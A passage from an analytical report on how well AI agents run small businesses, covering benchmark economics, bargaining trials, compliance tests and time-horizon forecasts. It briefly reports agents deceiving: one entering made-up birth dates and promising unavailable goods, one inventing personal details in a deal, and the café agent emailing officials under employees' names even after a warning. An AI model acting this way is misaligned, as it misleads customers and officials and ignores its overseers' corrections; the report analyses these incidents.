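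| What Fable sold | Sales | Revenue per sale | Spending per sale | Affordable click at 1.7% | Affordable click at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funeral programmes | 2 | $169 | $421 | $2.87 | $6.76 |
| Permit reports | 4 | $79 | $113 | $1.34 | $3.16 |
| Santa orders and translation | 5 | $9 | $65 | $0.15 | $0.35 |

The affordable prices in the table assume that every business had the same conversion rate, which is unlikely, but their revenues differ enough to matter. A $9 product can't support paid search advertising unless clicks are extremely cheap or customers come back and buy more. Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow would have needed about 37 sales instead of five to cover their spending.

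Rescheck Desk, which sold the permit reports, came much closer to breaking even. It spent about $450 and made four sales, but needed six to cover that. If such a business averaged four sales over many runs, it would make six or more in about one run in five by chance. The funeral business made two sales and needed five to break even.

Repeat orders could help Rescheck Desk more than better advertising. A builder who needs one energy report may need another for the next house. The business spent $113 to win each sale, so a customer who ordered again without clicking on another advertisement would bring in $158 in total and turn that loss into a $45 gain. Families buying funeral programmes are unlikely to return soon, so that business has to recover its advertising costs from the first order.

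### Is 4% a fair comparison?

Luck probably doesn't explain the gap between 1.7% and 4%, even with only 11 sales. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales on average, and very rarely as few as 11.

The age of the businesses may explain more of the low conversion rate. People who clicked on Fable's advertisements reached websites that were at most three days old and probably had few reviews or past customers. A person who opened the same shop on the same day would have had the same difficulty. Conversion also depends on the product, since someone who needs a permit report by tomorrow is more likely to buy than someone browsing for Christmas gifts. A fair test would give human founders $1,000, the same rules and the same 77 hours. Without that test, readers can't tell how much of the 1.7% figure reflects the AI manager's faults and how much reflects the ordinary problems of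 a new shop.

Advertising platforms would probably treat the two alike, but other websites might not. Agents repeatedly encountered forms designed for people to fill in. According to Faisal, Neon twice entered a made-up date of birth when it signed up for a service. Fable refused to do so and called it "a false statement about identity." Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses.

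Astra's refusal is defensible, since Andon had opened the businesses' bank accounts and might have been held responsible for whatever Astra agreed to. But an agent that can't accept terms of service can open almost no accounts. Neon's approach worked better in the short run because it completed tasks that the other models passed to a person, though a business could lose its accounts if a service later asked for proof of age. Neon also promised customers things it did not have yet.

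These tasks make it hard to tell how independent the businesses were. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, yet he reports that Astra asked for it 21 times and that the models sent some tasks to a human. It is unclear how many of those requests anyone granted. If a person had spent ten minutes on each of Astra's requests, the three and a half hours of work would have cost $105 at the $30 an hour used in earlier examples. That would raise Astra's loss by almost a quarter and narrow its lead over Fable.

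Andon had also supplied the bank and payment accounts in advance, much as the simulations do. Saul's trouble with its cards shows how much time even a few faulty connections can waste. The agents in MMM-Bench did not start from nothing, although they still needed ideas, websites and customers.

### Three days before Christmas

The timing helped some businesses and probably hurt others. Several names suggest Christmas products, including Santa Picked Up, Jolly Take and Pine & Crew. People buy such things in early December, so three days then may bring in as much as several weeks in spring. A Santa business that just broke even in December would have to cover its costs with that money until the following autumn. Other sellers compete for the same shoppers before Christmas and may bid up the price of advertisements for everyone, including a business that sells permit reports.

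AI has also brought more competitors into the Santa business. Planet Money's *AI is coming for Santa's job* (2026) describes Anne Gaskell, who used her credit cards to start a business in 2004 selling personalized phone calls from Santa. Parents fill in a form about their child, and an actor calls and talks with the child for three to five minutes. Gaskell now competes with companies that sell cheaper calls from an AI Santa.

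Santa Picked Up seems, from its name, to have entered a similar market, and it earned less than $11 per sale. If an agent can build a business in a day, others can copy it just as quickly. The rule against selling what a chatbot offers for free excludes the products that are easiest to copy, but another agent with the same idea can still compete. Gaskell's actors might be harder to copy, but they would be an advantage only if parents will pay extra for them.

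A 77-hour run also gives one-off costs too much weight, since a web address bought for a year counts in full against three days of sales. If Rescheck Desk had spent $50 of its $450 on one-off purchases, its running costs would have been $400, and five sales would nearly have covered them. A short run also limits the benefit of learning, because an agent that learns on the second day which search terms bring buyers has only one day left to use that knowledge.

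A short test can also make a business look more profitable than it is, because unhappy customers may not ask for refunds until the test is over. A builder might not learn within three days whether the local authority has accepted a $79 permit report. If Rescheck Desk later refunded one of its four customers, its loss would rise from $134 to $213. An error that delayed construction could lead to a much larger claim. Funeral programmes carry a similar risk, because a misspelled name would be hard to correct after the service.

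### The missing computing bill

The reported losses exclude computing costs, which Andon did not publish, according to Faisal. The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs experiment used about $2,800 of computing over 72 hours, or roughly $5.60 an hour each. At that rate, running 15 businesses for 77 hours would cost about $6,400, more than twice the loss Andon reported. This estimate is rough because the models and surrounding software differed, and Bottleneck Labs' agents were idle for much of the time.

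On the same assumption, Rescheck Desk's computing would have cost about $430, more than the $316 its customers paid, so the business would have lost money even if its Google advertisements had been free.

Andon concludes that the best models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. The best support for that view is Rescheck Desk, which fell two sales short of the four it needed in 77 hours to cover its costs other than computing. With computing included, it would have needed about 11 sales, assuming the extra customers required no more advertising or work.

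The computing bill might fall quickly after the first week. Building a website and choosing a product use a lot of computing once, whereas writing the fiftieth permit report might use very little, especially if the agent has turned the task into an ordinary program. But if computing fell to $5 a day and each report still cost $113 to sell, the business would lose $34 on every new customer, plus the $5 a day. More sales would increase the loss unless customers returned or the agent found a cheaper way to reach them.

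## Which business activities are easiest to automate

Rescheck Desk could produce a permit report and take payment for it, but it spent $113 to win each $79 order. The other cases are just as uneven, so this section compares them one activity at a time. It also uses two further tests to fill gaps in the evidence. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold employees' belongings. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow a payment company's rules.

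| Activity | How far agents manage alone | Case that shows it | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product | Many ideas, few that sell | Five of Andon's 15 online businesses made a sale | Choose the type of business, as with the shop and café |
| Building it | Almost entirely, if it is software | Saul's app and the online businesses | Make anything physical |
| Winning customers | Poorly | Seven agents drew 11 genuine visitors | Provide a location or an audience |
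| Pricing and bargaining | Well with other agents, unevenly with people | Project Deal and the office shop | Design the pricing procedure |
| Buying stock | Good at finding suppliers, poor at quantities and timing | The café | Approve some orders and receive deliveries |
| Delivering | Fully for digital goods, hardly at all for physical ones | Online reports and the office shop | Carry, stack, cook and clean |
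| Supervising staff | Good at hiring, poor at rotas and discipline | The shop and the café | Act as legal employer and carry out dismissals |
| Bookkeeping and compliance | The best models usually follow written rules but often leave jobs unfinished | BizAgentBench | Spot legal problems and answer to officials |
| Proving identity and signing | Not in their own name | The café | Open accounts and sign |
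| Resisting manipulation | Better than in 2025, but unreliably | The newsroom kiosk and Vendo | Undo bad deals |

### From an idea to a paying customer

Business ideas now cost almost nothing. Bill Gross, who runs the start-up incubator Idealab, is giving away 1.2 million AI-generated ideas (Kahn, 2026). It is harder to know which ones people will pay for. Testing every idea on the list with a $200 advertising trial would cost $240 million. An agent can shorten the list by reasoning, but it may misjudge what customers want, as Luna did when it stocked too many scented candles in its shop.

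Building an online product is also cheap, and agents are good at it. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that its agent, Saul, impressed the testers with its engineering and creative thinking, but not enough for them to let it run for more than a day. An agent can immediately test a program it has written by running it, but it can't test an advertisement this way because the result depends on how strangers respond.

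The café had some success with larger customers. PYMNTS reports that one customer paid Mona $952 for 300 codes redeemable for coffee. A start-up paid $317 to put its name on a pastry for three months. If the café's reported revenue of about $4,659 for its first two weeks includes both deals, they made up more than a quarter of it.

That fits the advice of the marketing writer Seth Godin, who observes in *Building a second-wave AI business* (2026) that most founders without outside funding aim at price-sensitive customers and then wonder why they struggle to grow. He recommends selling to people and organizations that have expensive problems and the money to solve them. But Mona's buyers may have come because a café with an AI manager was in the news, and an unknown website can't count on similar offers.

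### Bargaining between agents

For Project Deal, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in December 2025 and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents acting for the employees then advertised the goods on Slack, made offers and agreed prices without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals in a week, worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each on average. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them in person.

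Anthropic also ran three copies of the market whose deals did not count. In two of them, it randomly gave about half the participants the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got an estimated $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. A trader who bought and resold an item would therefore make $5.13 more with Opus, about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect.

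A stronger model's bargaining advantage shrinks when the other side has a strong model too. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers. Anyone can pay to use the same model, so bargaining skill alone is unlikely to keep a business profitable for long. The advantage could last longer than expected, though, because participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and people who don't notice they are getting worse prices have little reason to switch.

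The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and were spending Anthropic's money, and few had a reason to cheat. Even under these conditions, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another invented details about moving house while arranging a day out with somebody's dog. Inventing details in a sales conversation could lead to a claim for misrepresentation.

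Agents have done less well at setting prices for a whole shop. According to Anthropic, Claudius raised a price in response to high demand only once in its first month, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

### Stock and staff

Claudius quickly found two sellers of Dutch products when an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk. Mona also found suppliers easily, but it missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times and had to buy from an expensive grocery service. It placed ten orders with another supplier within 48 hours, which wasted $106 on delivery, according to PYMNTS.

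Remembering a weekly deadline takes almost no intelligence, unlike finding an obscure drink. A calendar alert and a rule that holds orders until a fixed day would have prevented most of Mona's extra charges.

In managing people, Mona made up for some of its mistakes by listening to them. The barista Kajetan Grzelczak asked for a sandwich fridge, and Mona compared prices and bought a cheaper cold plate. When he pointed out that sandwiches made in advance spoiled before anyone bought them, Mona agreed to stop having them made ahead, Nextgov/FCW reports. An agent that can't see the kitchen needs employees to tell it about such problems, and it would do worse with employees who didn't care.

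Andon warns, in a statement quoted by blooloop, that guaranteeing such employees' pay and legal protection will become "intractable" once humans can no longer stay involved. *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is weak evidence of actual harm because it includes AI-written text and claims both that no direct harm has occurred and that the café has violated labour rights.

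### Following a payment company's rules

Zhao and colleagues, most of whom work at the payments company Ant International, built 50 tasks from the procedures of a large payments company. The agent has 789 documents, some of them out of date, and 601 business tools. Another AI model plays the customer. To pass, the agent must do three things in the same run:

strict success = goal reached + process rules followed + nothing protected harmed

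If an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20, an agent that pays out the whole $60 fails, even if a refund later restores the balance. The customer must approve the exact terms of a payment before the agent makes it. If the terms change, the agent has to ask again.

Claude Opus 5 passed 64.0% of its runs and GPT-6 Sol 61.3%. Both failed more often by not finishing the job than by breaking a rule. Opus broke a rule in two of its 50 runs, neither of which reached the goal. GPT-6 Sol reached the goal in 97 of 150 runs and broke a rule in five of those 97. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B broke a rule in 14 of the 63 runs in which it reached the goal, so a business that checked only results would miss violations in more than a fifth of those runs.

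GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all three attempts at 40% of the tasks. If its failures had been spread evenly over the tasks, that figure would have been about 23%. The agent therefore seems to be dependable on only some of the tasks, and a business could assign it just those.

The most useful result for someone designing a business is that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better when the customer supplied every relevant fact at the start. It then passed 70.0% of its runs, compared with 43.3% normally and 50.0% when the researchers gave it the right documents. For a standard product, a good order form could collect many of these facts. It would help less if the customer didn't yet know what to ask for.

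These tasks combine deadlines, limited funds and conflicting documents, so AI systems should do better at ordinary bookkeeping. But the test leaves out some temptations of real business. Mona, for example, wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. After a warning, it did the same under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS.

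Willison (2026) thinks a person should approve any outgoing action that affects outsiders. That would probably have stopped those emails, but it takes time. If an agent sends 30 messages a day and each takes a minute to check, the checking costs $15 a day at $30 an hour. That adds up to $450 a month, which could easily be a small online business's whole profit.

### Accounts and signatures

Agents can already operate bank accounts that belong to someone else. Saul's account was with Meow, a financial platform for businesses. According to Meow's *How AI Agents Compliantly Operate Business Accounts Within KYC and AML Rules*, human operators pass identity checks for each company and then authorize agents to act within limits. Elsewhere, Meow says that the business remains the verified account holder and that its people can require approvals or cut off the agent immediately. Meow is promoting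 its own service, and other banks may be stricter.

The Patriot Act and the Bank Secrecy Act require US banks to verify their customers, which includes collecting tax numbers, according to PYMNTS's *Tax ID Rule Changes Open Door for AI-Powered Bank Verification*. KPMG's *Banking Services, Customer Due Diligence, and Know-Your-Customer* lists accurate information about account holders among the government's near-term priorities. Neither source suggests that an AI agent will soon be able to open an account in its own name.

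The paperwork is a minor expense for an autonomous business with a human owner. It takes two hours, which costs $60 at the usual rate, and the owner may never have to repeat it. But a company of the kind Bayern describes, with no members or staff, might be unable to operate, because Meow's arrangement needs a person who can pass the checks. That person could also cut off the agent's access to the money, and so would have much of an owner's power.

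Korosec (2026), head of compliance at the financial technology firm Moneyhub, writes in *As AI agents transact, financial services must rethink compliance* that the whole system assumes a verified human behind every transaction. He expects customers to move into a supervisory role. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Gorelov calls for rules on verifying the agents themselves. Such rules might help a bank see which agent is acting and for whom, but they would not help an agent that acts on no one's behalf.

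Sweden's BankID shows why the obstacle is mainly legal. Signing with it requires a six-digit code, a fingerprint or a face scan, according to Fortune (2024). Software could enter the code, but the person who lent it would probably be responsible for whatever the agent signed. Mona got its outdoor seating permit because the police website did not require BankID, so what an agent can do in Sweden depends partly on which offices' websites require it.

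### Leaving less to argue about

Agents have become harder to trick since Claudius's first month, but a business can also limit the deals an agent can make. Anthropic reports that its employees tried to buy gold bars from the office shop below market value to resell at a profit. A program that looks up the gold price and refuses to sell below it would prevent such sales, however persuasive the customer is.

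Fixed prices, payment in advance and a written refund rule protect a business in a similar way. A seller of $79 reports would probably lose little by refusing to bargain, but a builder who refused to discuss the price of an extension would have few clients.

### Six features of an easy business

The evidence suggests six features that make a line of business suitable for an agent:

1. **Little persuasion.** Customers already want the product and are looking for it, because agents are poor at creating demand.
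2. **A standard product.** A form can collect what the agent needs to know.
3. **Delivery that software can check.** The agent finds out about a failure before the customer complains.
4. **Small losses per mistake.** One bad order doesn't use up the profit from hundreds of good ones.
5. **Inputs for sale online.** The agent can order them and compare prices without a visit.
6. **No licence or personal signature.** The business doesn't have to wait for a person who may refuse.

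The fourth feature depends on profit as well as on the size of the loss:

tolerable error rate = profit per order ÷ cost of one error

Suppose a business earns $20 per report and pays $100 in refunds and corrections for each wrong one. It breaks even if one report in five is wrong. A café that earns $2 per coffee can tolerate far fewer errors. If a case of food poisoning leads to a $20,000 claim, the café breaks even if one cup in 10,000 causes a case. An expert quoted by the news agency UNB said a food safety failure at Mona's café would also raise the question of who was responsible.

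If a builder earns $4,000 on each extension and a serious error costs $20,000, the builder breaks even when one job in five has a serious error. A job might involve 200 decisions about measurements, materials and the order of work, so the builder loses money if more than one decision in 1,000 causes a serious error.

The next table lists seven businesses from easiest to hardest to operate. The order is a judgement, since nobody has tested all seven under the same conditions. It gives little weight to persuasion, which affects profit more than it affects daily operation.

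| Business | Little persuasion | Standard product | Checkable delivery | Small losses | Inputs online | No licence or signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File storage | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Digital reports | Partly | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Matching platform | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Equipment rental | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
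| Shop | Partly | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Café | Partly | Mostly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Building firm | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |

File storage is the easiest activity to automate because a program can rent the space, store a file, fetch it back and check that every byte is the same. Complaints about illegal files still require judgement, and a lost file may be worth far more to the customer than the storage fee.

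**Digital reports** are nearly as easy. The agent can turn the calculation into a program and check the arithmetic, but it can't tell whether a local authority will accept the result. A report that needs a licensed engineer's signature would belong much lower in the table.

A matching platform brings together buyers and sellers, or clients and tradespeople. Anthropic's Project Deal is the closest test, and its AI agents handled more than 500 listed items without human intervention. A 10% commission would have earned about $400 in the week, and 46% of participants said they would pay for such an agent. But Anthropic supplied both the buyers and the sellers, and finding them is the hardest part of starting a platform. Its employees also met to exchange the goods, whereas strangers would need delivery and someone to settle disputes.

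**Equipment rental** is harder to automate because the goods wear out. A $400 pressure washer in an electronic locker might rent four times a month at $40 a day. Cleaning and inspecting it takes 20 minutes per rental, or $10 in labor. After labor, $30 a month for the locker and $5 in payment fees, the washer earns $85 a month. If one customer in 20 ruins or steals it, the average loss is $20 per rental, and the monthly profit falls to $5. A deposit would help, but someone has to judge whether a scratch was already there.

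**A shop** also has to deal with a lease, a clerk and theft. Its goods don't spoil, so a bad order only ties up money for a while. An unstaffed kiosk in an office is easier to automate and would rank close to equipment rental.

**A café** has all the shop's difficulties, plus cooking, hygiene and food that goes off. The agent can't taste the coffee, and it can't tell that a fridge has stopped working unless someone has installed a sensor.

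**A building firm** is the hardest of these to automate. Every site is different, mistakes may stay hidden inside a wall for years, and many places require a licence. Luna hired painters and a contractor to fit out the shop, which shows that an agent can be a builder's client. But a building firm promises the finished work to a client, so an agent running one would have to judge the workmanship itself.

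### If an agent can run it, another can copy it

Most of these features also help competitors. Anyone with the same AI model can start a business that sells a standard product, buys its inputs online and needs no licence. Godin writes that companies selling cheaper ways of working will find it hard to win "a race to the bottom", because someone can always promise larger savings.

Profit can disappear quickly in a small market. Suppose customers buy 20 permit reports a month at $79 each, and each report costs $10 to make. That leaves $1,380 to cover the sellers' other costs, and each seller spends $400 on computing, advertising and a website.

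| Sellers | Share of the $1,380 | Monthly profit each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,380 | $980 |
| 2 | $690 | $290 |
| 3 | $460 | $60 |
| 4 | $345 | −$55 |

The table assumes that nobody cuts prices. If two competing sellers cut their prices to $49, each loses $10 a month. Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily help them either. If every seller's other costs fell to $100, a single seller would earn more, but the market would have room for 13 sellers, each barely covering its costs. Most of the benefit would probably go to customers.

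Small markets have some protection under the same figures, because a fourth seller would have little reason to enter. Featherless AI, which hosts AI models for customers, relies on this. SaaS Club's *Kill your own product when the experiment beats it* reports the company's claim that the hundred most popular models attract ten or more hosting companies each, while Featherless is typically the only host for the rest. Most providers don't think it's worth reserving a processor for a model with fewer than a million requests a month. Featherless can serve such models because it switches between them quickly. An agent might look for similarly small markets, but it would need a comparable way to keep its costs down.

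The price advantage that Stanley saw in having no owner disappears if rivals don't cover their own costs. Unlike a self-supporting program, a hobbyist who ignores the computing bill or a company running an experiment for publicity can sell below cost for months.

Using a person for a small part of the work may be an automated business's best defence against copying. Suppose a licensed engineer checks and signs each report for $60, and the signature lets the business raise its price from $79 to $200. The margin before other costs rises from $69 to $130, and a competitor can't copy the business without also finding an engineer. The software can still make all the business decisions, though the engineer may refuse to sign or may ask for more money.

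These businesses therefore rank differently on profit than on ease of operation. File storage falls towards the bottom on profit because a large provider can put a small one out of business by cutting prices. Digital reports for a neglected group of customers look like the best combination of profit and ease, especially if those customers come back. Equipment rental may also do better than its place in the table suggests, since a competitor would need its own washer and locker in the same neighbourhood. A matching platform is hard to copy once many people use it, but an agent that can't win customers will rarely get that far. Building firms can earn the most per job, but for now an agent would need so much human help that hiring a manager would make as much sense.

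One of the larger incomes reported in this field comes from selling the tools. In Indie Hackers' *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months*, the founder of Polsia, a platform for autonomous companies, claims revenue at a rate of $4.5 million a year with no employees. His figures are unaudited and don't match the headline, since $500,000 a month would come to $6 million a year. He attracts customers himself by posting the company's numbers online. He lists having thousands of companies on Polsia "each generating real revenue" as a long-term goal.

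## How greater capability could open more complex businesses

An agent that sells permit reports finishes each order in a few steps and soon hears if something is wrong. A building firm may make 200 decisions before its client can judge the result. Four features make a business complex for an agent:

1. Decisions depend on one another. If a sales forecast is wrong, the stock order, the rota and the prices based on it will probably be wrong too.
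2. Feedback is slow. An agent that undercharges by $50 a day loses $100 if it notices after two days, but about $9,000 if it notices after six months.
3. More people have to coordinate. Three people form three pairs who could misunderstand each other, and 30 people form 435.
4. One error can cost more. A bad report means a refund, whereas a bad foundation can bankrupt the builder.

A more capable model could help with all four. Whether it is capable enough depends largely on how often it makes mistakes that the business can't survive.

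### One fatal error in 35,000 decisions

Suppose an agent makes ten consequential decisions a day, and each has a 0.1% chance of ruining the business. Its chance of surviving a year is:

0.999^(10 × 365) = 0.999^3,650 ≈ 2.6%

If an agent made ten decisions a day that could each ruin a business, and avoided a fatal error in 99.9% of them, about 97 of every 100 businesses it ran would fail within a year. For 90% to survive, it could make only about one fatal error in 35,000 decisions. A larger business with 100 such decisions a day would need a rate of about one in 350,000.

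The example is harsh because most bad decisions lose money without closing the business, as Mona's 3,000 rubber gloves did at the café. Suppose the agent makes serious mistakes at the same rate, about 3.65 a year, but each costs $5,000. A shop with $17,000 in reserve can absorb three and has about a 50% chance of getting through the year. With $32,000 it can absorb six, and its chance rises to 92%. Capital can make up for some unreliability, but the shop still has to earn back the average of $18,250 a year that the mistakes cost.

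### Catching errors in time

The other remedy is to find and fix mistakes before they do damage. The next table uses the original ten decisions a day and 0.1% risk.

| Fatal errors caught in time | Fatal errors that remain | Chance of surviving a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 decisions | 2.6% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 16% |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| 97% | 1 in 33,000 | 90% |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 96% |

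Two independent checks that each catch 90% of errors would together catch 99%. But if the second check finds only half of what the first missed, they catch 95% and the chance of survival is 83%. A second copy of the same model may not do even that, since Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

Tests of freelance work suggest how unreliable an AI checker can be. The Center for AI Safety gives agents 240 real projects, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as a professional's. The best score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. When the researchers tried AI judges, the judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. Human judges scored it at 6.3%, so an AI judge would have passed about 18 jobs in every 100, and at most six of those would have satisfied a client.

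Better models may also leave errors that are harder to find. AA-Briefcase, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, gives models projects that would take weeks, with the information scattered across thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models overlook relevant files or produce unusable work. Stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that appear only when combining several sources. An owner who skims the result would probably approve it without noticing the missing details.

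Limiting the damage from an agent's mistakes is often easier than improving the checks on its work. A $500 test order of stock puts $500 at risk, while a three-year lease like Andon Market's commits the business to $270,000. Some mistakes are also easier to reverse than others. An online shop can restore yesterday's prices in a minute, whereas a builder has to rebuild a wall that was knocked down by mistake.

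### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress with time horizons, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

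If the working-week horizon means that an agent succeeds at tasks of that length half the time, the horizon for dependable work is much shorter. If the agent is equally likely to go wrong at any moment during a task, a 40-hour horizon at 50% success implies a horizon of about 13 hours at 80%, six hours at 90% and 35 minutes at 99%.

The same assumption gives a rough idea of how far agents are from running a business for a year. If the year is one task of 2,000 hours, roughly what a full-time manager works, and any failure would end the business, a 90% chance of success requires a 50% horizon of about 13,000 hours. Reaching that from 40 hours would take a little over eight doublings, or two and a half years at the reported pace. Catching nine in ten failures would reduce the required horizon to 1,300 hours and shorten the wait by about a year.

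This estimate could be far off, because most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, also describes tasks in the update that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

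Deciding which market to enter is closer to a judgment task than to coding. Developers have made models much better at code and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. A business decision that pays off after nine months gives a model far fewer chances to learn. Slow feedback may therefore hold back both model training and the agents that run businesses.

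OpenAI's records of its own work suggest a much shorter horizon. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. So the 50% horizon for this work was around three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

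In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He writes that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Growth looks faster at lower success rates. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length they could manage at those rates at least doubled in seven months. If that length started at three hours and doubled every seven months, it would reach the 13,000-hour horizon in about seven years.

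Progress might also speed up. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

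Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes trials of AI models on its staff's real office tasks. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Claude Opus 4.5 analysed some data and wrote an article that looked acceptable at first, but it had so many problems that the Epoch writer would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas, which operates a web browser, moved part of an article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack but then had trouble with the footnotes.

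The writer gave AI a 5% chance of producing a publishable article by the end of 2026, and expected the odds to reach 50% around late 2028 or early 2029. The 50% date for moving an article between websites was only slightly earlier, in mid-2028. These forecasts may prove too cautious, since the trials are weak evidence about current models. But the footnotes, like Saul's expired login, show how a small step can hold up an agent on a long task.

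### The price of a finished task

An agent that can do the work may still cost too much. The useful figure is not the price of one attempt but this:

price of a finished task = price of an attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Claude Fable 5 had the best results on AA-Briefcase in June 2026. The Decoder reports that it cost over $31 per task and met every requirement on 3% of tasks. That works out to more than $1,000 in computing for each fully correct result, not counting the cost of checking which results were correct. Many of the others were probably still useful to someone who could complete them.

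Developers say prices are falling quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it said the model beat its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost per task. It also claimed a higher score than Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), though that comparison used Fable's most expensive setting. OpenAI cut its price per token by only 20%, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens.

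Cheaper computing alone would not have made Rescheck Desk profitable, because it lost $134 before computing costs. Lower prices may also lead people to use more computing. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay, up 62% in a month. That spending may be worthwhile for a research laboratory, but Andon Market, which needed about $500 a day to break even, could not afford a manager that used that much.

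### Buying customers along with the business

Much of Rescheck Desk's loss came from the cost of finding customers, which an agent can avoid by taking over a firm that already has some. In July 2026 Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, announced plans to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and double its revenue in six months, as HotNews' *Un startup oferă un milion de dolari pentru o afacere* reports. Its AI would gradually take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. Co-founder Sam Pasupalak hoped to move on to businesses worth tens of millions of dollars, perhaps the following year.

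A buyer still pays for the customers through the purchase price. Suppose a software firm with 2,000 subscribers sells for $1 million, or $500 per subscriber. Each subscriber brings in $15 a month after ordinary costs, and 3% of them cancel every month. The average subscriber then stays for about 33 months and brings in about $500, so without new customers the buyer only recovers the price. If the agent reduces cancellations to 2%, the average stay rises to 50 months and each subscriber brings in $750, or $1.5 million in total.

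Buying an existing software business may suit an agent better than starting a shop. The agent could keep customers by fixing faults in the software and answering complaints, both of which agents do much better than advertising. The firm's existing bank accounts, reviews and sales records would also help. But an agent can also drive away customers the previous owner spent years winning.

By November, Skyfall AI had bought three small digital businesses and put a network of agents called Steve in charge. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that the first business's monthly revenue had risen by 127.7%. The second's revenue was still 3% below its level at purchase, and Steve had run the third for only a week. In its announcement, Skyfall presents the second result as a success, since that business's revenue had been falling for five years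 and had now stabilized.

The first result is impressive, but Skyfall announced revenue, not profit. If monthly revenue rose from $10,000 to $22,770, spending another $8,000 on advertising and $5,000 on computing would use up the entire $12,770 increase. Skyfall measured the growth over a quarter but says Steve had run the business for "over two months", so some of the increase may have come before it took over. There is also no similar firm under a human manager to compare it with.

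Steve did not run these businesses alone, either. A human owner sets the direction and makes the most important decisions. Before Steve acts, a separate program checks the decision against the owner's rules, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, the owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. Given the reliability arithmetic, this kind of check is needed, but it works only if the rules are good enough to identify dangerous decisions.

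Steve also had trouble coordinating its own agents. During a website update, a growth agent gave a task to an engineering agent, and the two kept passing it back and forth. One of them lacked the access to finish it. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. This is more useful than fixing a single update because it prevents the same failure next time.

Steve uses a program that models how customers, product use, revenue and costs affect one another. Steve forecasts the result of an action with the program, compares the forecast with what happened and corrects the program. In a business where results come slowly, the agent could get feedback sooner by trying a decision in simulation first. However, Stanciuc reports that people earned several times as much as leading AI models in a simulated amusement park that Skyfall had built earlier. Also, nobody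 knows in advance whether a simulation of a real firm is accurate.

Skyfall has set aside another $2 million to buy five start-ups and run them "completely autonomously". The start-ups' accounts would be much better evidence if they included the purchase price, the computing bill and the hours the owner spent on approvals.

### LoPucki's three advantages

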